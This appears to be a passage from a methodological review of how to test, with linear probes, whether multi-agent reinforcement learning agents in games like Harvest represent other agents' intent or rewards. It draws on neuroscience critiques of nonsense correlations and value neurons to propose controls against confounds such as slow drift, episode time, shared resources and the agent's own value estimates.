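In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) used two agents with memory, which start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and walk to goals at the ends of three corridors. Neither sees the other's goal, so each must infer it from the other's movements. Linear probes on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would choose. Cao scored them by macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and averages the result over the three corridors. The score rose from 0.344 at step 0, about the level of chance, to 0.903 at step 5. Accuracy at step 4 was 75.5%.

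The score of a decoder given only the partner's position might also rise from chance to 0.9 or above. Both agents start in a shared area, where position reveals little. After five steps, the partner may have entered its corridor, and its column on the grid then identifies which corridor it is in. Cao reports no position-only baseline. The chance-level score at step 0 suggests that the information came from watching the partner, but not that the agent represented a goal as well as a location.

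Cao also tried to change the agent's behaviour by adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's immediate actions but did not change its longer-term behaviour, so it is unclear whether the agent used the information the probe had found.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on driving policies' networks with probes on the raw input. The probes predicted which of 64 cells around a car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For a reinforcement learning policy trained on 10,000 scenes, the network probe's macro F1 was 0.056 higher than the input probe's at one second and 0.008 lower at four seconds.

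### When agents share a network

Cao's two agents ran on the same network, which Cao warns is a major confound because any intent a probe finds may be a product of the shared weights. For example, both agents could respond alike to the same scene. If a Harvest agent and its neighbour both head for the richest patch in view, the agent's own plan predicts where the neighbour will go and much of the reward it will collect. A probe could then succeed by reading the agent's own plan.

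The confound is easy to introduce by accident. The main SocialJax results for independently rewarded agents come from training with a single shared network. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks and found almost identical learning curves and training times, so researchers can easily avoid shared weights, at least in these games.

Separate networks can still learn the same habits, because they train on the same game with the same kind of reward. A stronger check pairs the probed agent with partners that behave differently. Matiisen and colleagues built partners that always went to one fixed landmark, wherever they started, and used them to test how well trained agents adapted. In one run, a trained agent and its original partners covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. When fixed partners left open a landmark that the agent rarely chose, the group covered all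 three in only 2%. The researchers did not report what the probes predicted in these episodes, in which a partner's goal would often have differed from its nearest landmark.

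## Episode time and slowly changing signals

If a group of Harvest agents strips its orchard in every episode, everyone earns a lot early and almost nothing later. Any activation that rises or falls steadily through the episode then predicts the others' rewards, even if it tracks neither agents nor apples. Because this trend recurs in every episode, collecting more episodes doesn't remove the correlation.

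Autocorrelation causes a different problem. A signal is autocorrelated if its value at one step resembles its values at the steps before, and two such signals often rise and fall together over a single episode by coincidence. The match disappears in the next episode, but it can make a probe appear to succeed if researchers test the probe on steps from the same episodes they trained it on.

### How well a clock predicts rewards

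Perolat and colleagues use a sustainability metric to measure how early a group eats. They average the steps on which each agent receives a reward, then average over agents. An even spread of rewards over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and earlier eating gives a lower figure. During training, the metric declined steadily while the agents were naive, dropped sharply once they began emptying the map, and later rose slightly above its original level. In groups that trained without the beam, it ended considerably lower.

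An invented example shows what this metric implies for a probe. Suppose that six other agents eat 200 apples in every episode, at a rate that falls exponentially, and that luck alone decides the exact steps. A predictor that knows only the step number would have these R² values for the six agents' total reward over the next 50 steps:

| Mean step at which the others eat | Best curve through time | Straight line through time |
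|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Mohamed and colleagues' self-interested Harvest agents ate at step 46 on average, which is close to the top row. Real episodes don't all follow the same curve, so time would explain somewhat less than the table shows. A mean eating step of 500 doesn't rule out a trend, since a group that eats only in the first and last 100 steps has the same mean.

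An agent's network can encode episode time even if the agent doesn't count steps. Perolat and colleagues' networks had no memory, so they could encode time only from what was visible in the scene, such as how bare the map looked. A network with memory can also encode it internally. If its activity starts from the same state in every episode and drifts from there, the drift tracks the time, whether or not the agent uses it.

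A probe can combine hundreds of activations that change at different speeds, so it can fit a curve as well as a straight line. A baseline that uses only the step number would miss most of the trend in the top row. A better one predicts the mean label at each step across the training episodes. Researchers can then score the probe against it:

R² beyond time = 1 − (sum of squared probe errors) / (sum of squared errors of the step means)

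After subtracting the step means, a probe that relies only on a clock scores about zero. But where the trend is strong, this adjustment also removes most of the variance. In the top row, only 2% remains, all of it due to luck, so a probe on a welfare-tracking agent would score about zero too. The adjusted score is informative only if episodes differ, such as when some groups empty the orchard by step 200 and others by step 600.

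### Opposite trends in two versions of Cleanup

Rewards can rise with time as well as fall. In the Cleanup game of Hughes and colleagues, the river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so rewards start at zero and rise only if some agents clean it.

Guo and colleagues describe the opposite start for SocialJax, where the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. After that, one more square becomes polluted with probability 0.5 per step. In a hypothetical river of 100 squares where apple growth stops at 40% pollution, apples would grow at the maximum rate until step 50. If nobody cleaned, growth would fall to zero by about step 130. A probe that relied on elapsed time would associate later steps with higher rewards in one version and lower rewards in the other.

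Guo and colleagues' results don't fit their description well, though. Guo and colleagues report that apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river, and their individually rewarded agents earned about zero. If the river started clean, some apples should grow early on, whoever is playing. The description may mean only that the river starts dirty and no new waste appears in the first 50 steps. A researcher can check this by plotting the mean reward at each step over a few hundred episodes, and should do so for any version of the game before interpreting a probe.

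### Why researchers should hold out whole episodes

Slow signals contain much less independent information than their length suggests. Suppose that an activation and another agent's income are unrelated, and that each has a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring steps. If each signal is a fading memory of random shocks, n steps are worth roughly

n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent samples, where a and b are the two correlations. A 1,000-step episode is then worth about ten. By chance alone, the two signals would typically have a correlation of around 0.3 in one direction or the other, ten times what 1,000 independent samples would give. A probe with several hundred weights could easily fit such coincidences within one episode.

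Neuroscientists call these matches nonsense correlations. Guido Meijer satirized the error of mistaking them for real relationships in a 2021 study, reporting that 70% of the neurons in a set of mouse recordings correlated with the price of cryptocurrency (The Transmitter, *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*).

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how often common methods make it. Each simulation generated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and, independently, a behavioural signal. The signal either switched between two values in blocks or drifted continuously. A standard significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations of each kind. Harris then tried cross-validation, which fits a predictor on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The predictor beat a guess made without the neurons in this share of simulations, although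 there was nothing to find:

| How Harris split a single session | Signal that switches in blocks | Signal that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier blocks | 1% | 61% |

Splitting one episode's steps at random into training and test sets would fail for the same reason. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the test set would contain near-copies of training steps. If the label is the reward over the next 50 steps, the labels at steps 500 and 501 also share 49 of their 50 steps. Holding out a block of consecutive steps removes most of these near-copies, but a chance correlation between slowly changing signals can continue from one block into the next.

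Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the whole experiment. By this standard, a probe has to predict rewards in new episodes with the weights it learned on old ones. For the same reason, a researcher computing a confidence interval from a hundred test episodes should resample the episodes, not the 100,000 steps they contain.

Separate episodes can also share a slow drift if researchers record them while the agents are still learning. Harris describes a similar case in animals, where recording quality and the animal's performance both decline over successive sessions, so the two look related. Freezing every agent before recording avoids this. A study that compares several stages of training should score each stage separately.

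Even with frozen agents, holding out whole episodes protects only against coincidences, not against a clock.

### Random walks that looked like value neurons

Research on the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, shows that slow signals can seriously mislead a field. In many experiments, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change occasionally. Researchers estimate each action's value, the reward the animal should expect from that action given its past choices and rewards. They look for neurons whose activity follows one of the two action values but not the other. Published studies had reported such activity in 12–40% of striatal neurons, depending on the significance threshold.

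Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, first tested this method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing depended on one action value. It identified 42% of them, missing the rest mainly because individual spike counts are noisy. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted in a random walk unrelated to the task. The method labelled 42% of these as value neurons too, although chance should have produced just under 10%.

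Real neurons gave similar results when the researchers paired them with action values from unrelated simulations, which the neurons could not have encoded. The method still labelled many neurons as encoding these values: 36% from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats, and 43% from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, of rats in a learning task.

Longer experiments don't solve the problem. The significance test treats every trial as independent evidence, so weaker relationships pass as trials accumulate. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false value neurons did not fall. They also tried several corrections from earlier studies, such as shuffling spike counts within blocks or adding the neuron's recent activity to the regression. The corrections still produced too many false positives because they removed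 only part of the slow drift.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed two alternatives. One compares a neuron's fit to the action values of its own session with its fit to those of other sessions. A neuron counts only if the first fit is unusually strong by the standard of the second. The other alternative changes the experiment by randomly mixing trials from four colour-coded contexts, each with its own fixed chances of reward. In the simulations, the three methods performed as follows:

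| Method | True value neurons found | Random-walk neurons wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% |
| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | About 10% |
| Randomly mixed trials | 59% | 8.5% |

The comparison with other sessions brought false positives down to chance but also lost almost a third of the true detections. The researchers then applied it to the rat basal ganglia recordings, this time using the action values from the animals' own sessions. Standard regression labelled 32% of the neurons as value neurons, while the comparison labelled only 3.6%. About 2% would be expected by chance, because the comparison used two tests, each at a 1% threshold. Most of the apparent value signal in those recordings may therefore have come from slow drift, but because the comparison misses many true value neurons, it can't show that there were none.

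Regressing on an animal's estimated action values still produced false value neurons in the mixed trials, because those estimates change slowly even when the trials are shuffled. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein avoided this by using the fixed chances of reward in each context as predictors, and only the last 200 of 400 trials, when the simulated animal had mostly learned those chances. None of these tests for slow drift can settle their second objection, that a neuron may encode another quantity related to value.

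### The reply from the recording laboratories

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from 27 rats with four stricter tests in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. One was Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison with other sessions. Another, which Harris calls the pseudosession method, compared the neuron with simulated sessions. The other two compared the behaviour with artificial versions of the neuron's own activity. In three of the tests, more neurons than expected by chance tracked action values in every brain area except one part of the striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer such neurons, but still found value signals in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

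Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison may be too strict for their data. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched with every block. Action values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. A neuron that did encode value would also fit the action values from many other sessions well, so its fit to those from its own session would not stand out.

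They prefer the tests that use artificial activity, which is made by phase randomization. This method splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each by a random amount and adds them up. The result fluctuates about as fast as the original but should have lost any link to behaviour. In Harris's simulations, however, the method produced many false positives. A phase-randomized signal always ends close to where it began, and if the original did not, the new one contains extra rapid fluctuations. These make it worse at predicting slow behaviour, so the original seems to predict behaviour better than it should by comparison.

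The disagreement depends partly on how unrelated activity changes over time. Shin and colleagues checked their tests on simulated neurons whose firing rates kept returning to an average, and standard regression labelled just over 10% of these as value neurons, when 5% would be expected by chance. Harris used abrupt, lasting shifts, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used random walks, both of which are harder to remove. Activations in a depleting Harvest game would resemble these harder cases because the scene at the end of an episode is very different from the scene at the start. Phase randomization is therefore a poor choice for this game, and comparing episodes is safer.

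### Comparing an episode with other episodes

Suppose researchers have trained a probe and kept 100 episodes for testing. They first score its predictions for each test episode against that episode's rewards. They then randomly reassign the reward records among the episodes, keeping each reward at its original step, and score the same predictions again. After 1,000 reassignments, they count how often the predictions scored at least as well against the mismatched records as against the true ones. Harris advises using at least five sessions, which have 120 possible orderings.

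This test deals with both problems. A coincidence in the training episodes won't make the probe's predictions fit their own test episodes better than other episodes. A probe that tracks only elapsed time makes the same predictions in every episode, so its predictions fit the records of other episodes just as well.

Shin and colleagues' objection applies even more strongly to Harvest because every episode starts with a full orchard. If the average course of an episode explains 90% of the variance in rewards, a perfect probe would score 1.0 on the right records and 0.8 on the wrong ones. The gap of 0.2 understates how well the probe works. It should be easy to detect with 100 test episodes, but a neuroscientist with a few sessions might miss it. Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap along with its significance.

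An agent that represents only the apple supply would also pass this test. The orchard collapses early in some episodes and lasts in others, so the agent would predict the rewards of its own episode better than those of another.

For a single long recording, Harris suggests a linear shift test, which checks whether activity predicts simultaneous behaviour better than it predicts behaviour from slightly earlier or later. With 19 shifts in each direction, the test gave false positives in under 3% of simulations and detected 89–100% of true relationships. But one of the two signals has to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't depend on the time since the start. A depleting Harvest game violates this, though a group that keeps its orchard stocked might come close. Neighbouring steps are also so similar that each shift might need to be 20 steps long. In a 1,000-step episode,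 19 such shifts in each direction would leave only the middle 240 steps to predict.

### Decoding changes instead of levels

Researchers can also remove slow drift by decoding changes between trials. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice and five recurrent neural networks to choose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing, and could decode value signals from both. For the mice, they predicted the change in value between adjacent trials from the change in neural activity, because value and activity might both drift over a session. When they paired activity with values from other sessions, this decoder's accuracy was close to zero, and closer to zero than the accuracy of a decoder that used the levels themselves. When activity and values came from the same session, its accuracy was well above this baseline.

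The comparison with other sessions was important to that design. Harris tried to remove drift by subtracting from each signal the part predicted by its previous value, but standard tests still gave too many false positives. Harris considers this approach useful alongside a stricter test, but not as a replacement for one.

In the mouse task, every trial has a choice and an outcome, but most steps in Harvest bring a given agent no reward. The choice of label therefore matters even more. If y(t) is another agent's reward over the next 50 steps, its change from one step to the next is

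y(t + 1) − y(t) = r(t + 51) − r(t + 1)

This depends on only two steps, and luck largely decides whether the agent eats on either of them. A probe would do badly here even if the probed agent had an excellent estimate of how the other would fare. The fading trace of past reward works better. With a decay factor of 0.891, it changes by

e(t + 1) − e(t) = r(t + 1) − 0.109 · e(t)

so it jumps when the other agent eats and slowly declines otherwise. The probed agent could register the jump if it sees the other agent and has some memory. The cost is that the test covers only whether the agent notices individual rewards. It says little about whether the agent keeps track of a neighbour that has been doing badly for a long time.

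Decoding changes rather than levels removes the slow trend in apple supply but creates a new link between apples and rewards. Whenever a neighbour eats, the number of apples near it drops by one. A decoder could therefore detect the neighbour's reward from this drop, even if the agent represents only the apples near the neighbour.

The direction of this link could help tell the two explanations apart. Over a whole depleting episode, recent rewards tend to be higher when more apples remain, so a probe trained on levels would give apples a positive weight. When a neighbour eats, the prediction of a probe that relies on apples should fall slightly because one apple has gone, whereas the prediction of a probe that follows the neighbour's recent reward should rise. Researchers could train a probe on levels and check whether its prediction rises or falls at each bite, using only neighbours in view.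 A mixture of the two signals could still give an unclear result.

### Randomizing what the agents experience

Pseudosessions give a more reliable test if the researcher controls one of the signals. For example, the researcher could freeze a neighbour for 25 steps at times drawn from a fixed random rule, train a decoder to detect the freezes from the probed agent's activations, then draw 1,000 alternative schedules from the same rule and retrain the decoder on each. If the decoder fits the real schedule better than almost all the alternatives, the freezes affected the activations. Slow drift can't explain the difference, since it would help the decoder fit the alternatives just as much. But the test covers only the freezes, which take up a small part of each episode. A frozen neighbour also leaves more apples uneaten.

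The schedule must not depend on what the agents do. If the neighbour freezes only when the probed agent is nearby, the researcher can't simply redraw the times, because different behaviour would have led to different freezes. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) develops exact tests for experiments in which what a subject encounters depends on its earlier actions.

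A researcher could also mix trials randomly in a game by saving game states, along with the agents' memories, from many separate episodes and restarting play from them in random order for 50 steps at a time. Taking one measurement from each restart would avoid treating neighbouring steps as separate samples. To remove the time trend as well, the researcher would choose equal numbers of saved states with rich and poor orchards from each stage of an episode.

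This gives one sample for every 50 steps of play, but simulation is fast. Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest runs at about 790,000 steps per second with 4,096 copies of the game running at once and agents acting at random. Trained agents would be slower, but 10,000 restarts would still take only 500,000 steps. Finding suitable states may be harder. Bare orchards at step 30 and full ones at step 900 could be so rare in ordinary play that the researcher would have to create them.

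## The agent's own expected reward

The agent's forecast of its own future reward is harder to rule out than apple density. Many training methods require a network to estimate its own reward, while selfish training doesn't directly require it to count apples. Because all the agents eat from the same supply, an accurate estimate for one agent is often a reasonable estimate for its neighbours.

### How own value predicts the others' rewards

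Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, in which a deep network outputs both a policy and a value estimate. Training corrects each value estimate using the rewards that follow, and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. In networks like this, the value estimate is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant. A linear probe has the same form, so it can recover the agent's own value estimate exactly from that layer.

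Suppose a selfish agent joins the invented orchard where each agent eats an apple on 5% of steps in rich periods and 1% in poor ones. Its ideal value function takes one value when the orchard is rich and another when it is poor. A probe that only rescaled this value would explain 81% of the variance in six other agents' mean reward over the next 50 steps, as much as a predictor given the orchard's state. The probe could do this even if the agent had no information about the others.

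The agent's own value can even predict the others' rewards better than apple density does. In a steadily harvested patch, income rises and then falls as more apples are left standing. An accurate value function has to account for this, as well as for the time left and the number of rivals nearby. A probe may therefore still score well after an adjustment for apple density, even if its score comes entirely from own value. Own value predicts the others' rewards less well when the agent's situation differs from theirs, such as when it is out of play or alone in a rich territory.

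How easily a probe can find an agent's own value depends on which network it examines. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, mostly studied a Pong agent with separate networks for value and policy. A probe trained without labels found something like value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, this kind of probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, and only a probe trained on the value network's outputs could find value there. The researchers did not score their probes numerically, and the agent's value estimates were poor, staying roughly even until the ball had passed the agent. Probing only the policy network may weaken the confound, but it doesn't remove it.

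### Why a significance test doesn't separate correlated variables

Even if a regression of a network's activity on both the agent's own reward and the others' rewards finds that only the others' rewards are significant, the network may not track welfare. In their second objection to the studies of value neurons, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed how this inference fails.

They simulated a learner that never estimates how much reward an action will bring. A single number W sets its probability of choosing action 1:

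Pr(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

A reward makes the learner more likely to repeat its last choice, and a missing reward makes it less likely. The researchers then simulated neurons that encoded only the learner's choice probability. They fitted action values to the learner's choices, although the learner had not used such values, and regressed each neuron's activity on both values. The standard method classifies a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one of the two values. It wrongly classified 38% of the simulated neurons this way, compared with 9.5% expected by chance. Adding the learner's actual choice to the regression reduced the figure only to 36%.

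The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's value and falls with the other's, so all of these neurons were related to both values. Because their activity was noisy, both relationships were significant in only 14% of them. For example, if a neuron's two coefficients are 0.21 and −0.18, each with a standard error of 0.10, only the first is significant at the usual threshold, even though the two differ in size by just 0.03, well within the error. Showing that a neuron follows one variable more than another requires testing the difference directly.

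In a probing study, this kind of analysis can point to the wrong answer. Suppose one unit in the selfish agent's network encodes only the agent's own expected reward. The reward the agent collects over the next 50 steps equals that expectation plus luck. In the invented orchard, the mean reward of the six others has the same expectation but only a sixth as much variance from luck. If researchers regress the unit's activity on both rewards, the others' mean gets six times as much weight as the agent's own reward, because it is a more precise measure of the orchard's state. In a small dataset, only the others' mean might be statistically significant. Researchers therefore need to compare the others' rewards with the agent's expected reward, not just with the reward it happens to collect.

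Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's solution is to regress a neuron's activity on the sum and the difference of the two actions' values, which are uncorrelated if the values have equal variance. Activity should vary only with the difference if the neuron encodes the probability of choice, and with both if it encodes one action's value. In their simulations, 32% of the true action-value neurons passed the tests for both, compared with 5% of the neurons that encoded choice probability.

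The same method could work with the agent's own expected reward and a neighbour's. A signal for shared supply should change only with their sum. A signal for the agent's own reward should rise with both the sum and the difference (own minus neighbour's), while a signal for the neighbour's reward should rise with the sum and fall with the difference. The researcher would have to make the two expected rewards vary equally and run the test only after learning has settled.

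Mixed signals remain a problem because a unit might follow a · own + b · neighbour's for any weights a and b. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that any line between categories is arbitrary. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, someone has to decide whether the unit counts as welfare-tracking, preferably before seeing the results.

### When the training reward includes the others' rewards

Some agents have a direct reason to represent others' rewards because their training rewards depend on them. Under a common reward, every agent receives the group's total:

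u_i = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_n

Here r_i is what agent i earns in the game and u_i is the reward it learns from. Because u_i is the group's reward, the agent's own value equals the group's value by construction. A probe that predicts the others' rewards may therefore show only that the agent has learned to forecast its training reward. The agent doesn't need to represent who eats the apples, since an apple adds the same amount to u_i whoever eats it.

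Reward exchange, which Willis and colleagues used, lets each agent keep a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

u_i = s · r_i + (1 − s) · (mean reward of the others)

With s at 1, the agent is selfish. With s at 1/n, every agent receives the group's mean, which is the common reward on a smaller scale. Suppose that seven agents' rewards over some window vary equally, and that a predictor knows only one agent's training reward over that window. It would explain this much of the variance in the others' mean reward:

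| Share of its own reward the agent keeps | Agents' rewards unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 between any two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (selfish) | 0 | 0.43 |
| 46% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 29% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 14% (common reward) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

When agents share a common reward, an agent's own value can explain most of the variance even if their individual rewards are unrelated. Willis and colleagues' full-time cleaner is the extreme case. Its training reward came entirely from the other agents, so an accurate value function would forecast their income.

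When an agent's training reward includes the other agents' rewards, researchers should measure its own prospects by the number of apples it will eat. Adjusting for the training reward instead would also adjust for the others' rewards. Researchers can look for moments when the group's total stays the same but the probed agent's share changes. A signal for the total should stay the same, while a signal for the others' rewards should rise as the agent's share falls.

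The target that Guo and colleagues gave some agents for splitting reward is called social value orientation. They express the actual split as an angle and penalize the agent for missing its target angle:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / r_i)

u_i = r_i − w · |target − θ|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty. The angle depends on the ratio of the rewards, not their amounts. For example, the angle is about 63° whether the others average 10 points and the agent earns 5, or the others average 2 and the agent earns 1. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to represent how its reward compares with the others', but not necessarily how much they earn. A probe that predicts how much the others earn could still succeed by using the apple supply.

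An agent with a target of 0°, which Guo and colleagues call individualistic, still has a reason to track others if w is above zero, because it loses reward whenever the others' mean rises relative to its own. A researcher who wants to compare against agents with no such reason should use ones trained on individual rewards alone. The formula is also undefined for steps in which nobody earns anything, which are common in Harvest, so a study should report how its code handles them.

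Inequity aversion penalizes both earning less than others and earning more. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the penalties compare the agents' fading traces of past reward, e:

u_i = r_i − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Each sum runs over the other agents. The first penalty is a simple model of envy and the second of guilt. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With five agents, all starting from traces of zero, an envious agent receives a penalty of 1.25 points on the step when one neighbour eats an apple, which is more than it would gain by eating an apple itself. If each trace falls by 10.9% per step and nobody else eats, the penalty adds up to about 11.5 points. Under the same conditions, a guilty agent that eats an apple receives a total penalty of about 0.46 points.

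An envious agent's value should therefore fall when a neighbour gets further ahead, while a guilty agent's value should rise when a neighbour catches up. A probe could use either relationship, but its weight on the agent's own value would need opposite signs in the two cases.

Because these agents receive every player's trace as an input, decoding others' past rewards shows only that the probed layer retains that information. Predicting future rewards is harder, but the probe would still have to outperform a decoder given the same traces and view of the game. Researchers could also feed the network false traces while leaving the game unchanged. If the probe's predictions followed the false traces, they would depend on the traces rather than on what the agent sees its neighbours do.

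### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Shared supply makes rewards rise and fall together, but competition for a particular apple makes one agent's gain another's loss. For two agents, one can write

own reward = S + C

neighbour's reward = S − C

where S is the part they share and C is the part they compete for. If S and C are unrelated, the correlation between the two rewards is

(Var S − Var C) / (Var S + Var C)

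In an invented game where S has a standard deviation of 3 and C of 1, the two agents' rewards have a correlation of 0.8, so a perfect forecast of the agent's own reward predicts the neighbour's with an R² of 0.64. If a researcher selects moments when supply is nearly constant, so that the standard deviation of S falls to 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.6. A probe that relies on the agent's own reward and keeps its original weights would then tend to predict high rewards for the neighbour when the neighbour does badly. Its R² would fall to −1.6, even if average rewards stayed the same.

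The last apple in a patch is a natural test of this kind when the probed agent and one neighbour are both heading for it and the label covers only the next few steps. If the probed agent is likely to get the apple first, a probe that relies on the probed agent's own value should predict more reward for the neighbour, while a probe that follows the neighbour's reward should predict less. A probe that relies on apple density should make the same prediction whichever agent is likely to get there first, because there is one apple in both cases.

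The neighbour's distance from the apple also predicts who will get it, so this test doesn't separate welfare-tracking from position. Guo and colleagues' selfish agents typically take the last apple in a patch, while agents trained on a common reward have learned to leave more apples. A researcher could control for position by placing either kind of neighbour at the same distance and checking whether the prediction changes with the neighbour's type. The probed agent would first need to see how each neighbour behaves.

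The window also has to be short. At Melting Pot's growth rates, the last apple in a five-square patch, if left uneaten, produces about one new apple every 250 steps. An agent that eats it gains one point immediately, but after about 250 steps the group has lost as much in regrowth. Over longer windows, eating the apple can therefore lower every agent's reward, including the eater's.

A game that is always competitive is as unhelpful as one in which rewards always rise together. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, and Dumas and colleagues used this symmetry to train their unlabelled probe. A probe for the opponent's reward could therefore succeed by reversing the sign of the agent's own value. The test works in Harvest only if the probe is trained where rewards usually rise together and then applied, with the same weights, where they compete.

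### Reward to oneself, to another and to no one

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem by controlling who receives each reward. In *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, monkeys performed a task in which rewards went to themselves, to another monkey or to neither. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex mostly encoded the monkey's own reward. In the anterior cingulate gyrus, some neurons encoded the other monkey's reward, some encoded the monkey's own and some encoded both.

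*Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* explains that neurons in a nearby area, the anterior cingulate sulcus, signal rewards that the monkey itself missed, whether the other monkey received them or neither monkey did. If the experiment had not included the "neither" outcome, these neurons would have seemed to encode the other monkey's reward.

Experiments with people use a similar control. In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, participants learned which of two symbols was more likely to earn points for themselves, for another participant or for no one. When learning for no one, they still saw points, but nobody received money for them, which controls for the effects of seeing points and learning about symbols. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* applied the same comparison to 28 patients with damage to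 the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Relative to their accuracy when learning for no one, the patients were less accurate than both control groups when learning for another person.

A design that varies each agent's prospects separately would suit a probing study best. Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023), in *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, seated two monkeys face to face and showed them pictures that predicted each monkey's chance of receiving water. In one block of trials, the subject's chance was 25%, 50% or 75%, while its partner's stayed at 20%. In the other block, the partner's chance varied and the subject's stayed at 20%. If researchers trained a probe on ordinary play and kept its weights fixed, a game with the same structure should give different results for different signals:

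| What the signal follows | Own prospects rise, neighbour's stay the same | Neighbour's prospects rise, own stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Rises | No change |
| Neighbour's reward | No change | Rises |
| Total reward | Rises | Rises |
| Own reward minus neighbour's | Rises | Falls |

Both blocks are necessary because, in the second block alone, a signal for total reward would look like a signal for the neighbour's reward. The pattern in the last row also occurs in animals. In Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda's *Social reward monitoring and valuation in the macaque brain*, monkeys licked more in anticipation as their own chance of water rose and less as their partner's rose, though the correlations were small, about 0.1 or less. The partner effect disappeared when an object replaced the partner. Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern, according to the review *Recent advances in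 understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. A decoder could therefore predict the partner's reward by giving a negative weight to a signal for the monkey's own subjective value.

Noritake and colleagues also tested whether information about the two rewards travels separately. They used a drug to silence a connection from the medial prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus. With the connection silenced, the partner's prospects had no detectable effect on licking in one monkey and a weaker effect in the other, while the effect of the monkeys' own prospects hardly changed. The behavioural results come from only two animals, but they are stronger evidence of a separate signal than decoding alone would provide.

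The timing of the measurement matters too. The two monkeys never received water on the same trial, and the partner's outcome came first. Before any outcome, the subject's chance of water in the second block was always 20%. Once the partner had received nothing, it rose to 27%, 40% or 80%, depending on the picture. Noritake and colleagues therefore measured licking before the first outcome. A probe tested afterwards could have used changes in the subject's own chance of water.

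In Harvest, a neighbour with better prospects normally eats more of the shared apples, leaving fewer for the probed agent. Giving the neighbour a separate supply would keep the probed agent's prospects constant, but a fuller supply would also put more apples in view. The "no one" condition could control for this by showing the same apples where no agent can reach them.

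## Adjusting for resource variables statistically

A researcher can test for welfare-tracking in recorded Harvest episodes, without running new games, by logging the apple density at every step and checking whether an agent's activations predict the other agents' rewards better than density does. However, a poor measure of density can make an agent that tracks only apples appear to track welfare, and adjusting for too much removes variation in the others' welfare along with variation in the apples.

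### The score of a pure density-tracker

Let W be the others' reward and D the apple density, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If a network encodes D and nothing else that bears on W, the best linear prediction of W is ρD. Its mean squared error is 1 − ρ², so the probe's R² is ρ². If ρ is 0.9, the probe has an R² of 0.81 even though the network represents nothing about other agents. The value 0.9 is illustrative, as are all results below that use it.

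Suppose the researcher now moves the probe, with its weights unchanged, to data where the correlation between density and reward is r. If the means and variances stay the same, its score becomes

R² = 2ρr − ρ²

This reaches 0 when r is 0.45, half the original correlation, and −0.81 when r is 0. The probe then does worse than a constant guess because it still predicts high rewards whenever apples are plentiful. Getting r to 0 usually requires redesigning the game. Statistical adjustment instead uses data from ordinary play to estimate the part of W that D doesn't predict.

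The simplest version fits one model on density alone and another on density plus the activations, then compares their scores on held-out episodes:

incremental R² = R²full − R²D

share of leftover variance explained = (R²full − R²D) / (1 − R²D)

If density alone gives an R² of 0.81 and the full model gives 0.84, the incremental R² is 0.03, or about 16% of the variance that density left unexplained. A study should report both figures, because 0.03 looks negligible on its own.

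The 16% should be judged against how much of the leftover variance was predictable at all. In the invented orchard with rich and poor periods, knowing the orchard's state also gave an R² of 0.81 for six agents' mean reward over 50 steps. The remaining 19% was due to chance, so no agent could have predicted any of it, however well it tracked the others. Replaying the game from saved states gives an estimate of how much variance is due to chance. Kramár and colleagues did this for another purpose, completing each episode five times from the same point and changing only the random seed used to sample the agents' actions. The variance between such completions can't be predicted from the saved state. If it makes up half of the leftover variance, the activations have explained about a third of the predictable part.

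### Conditional probing

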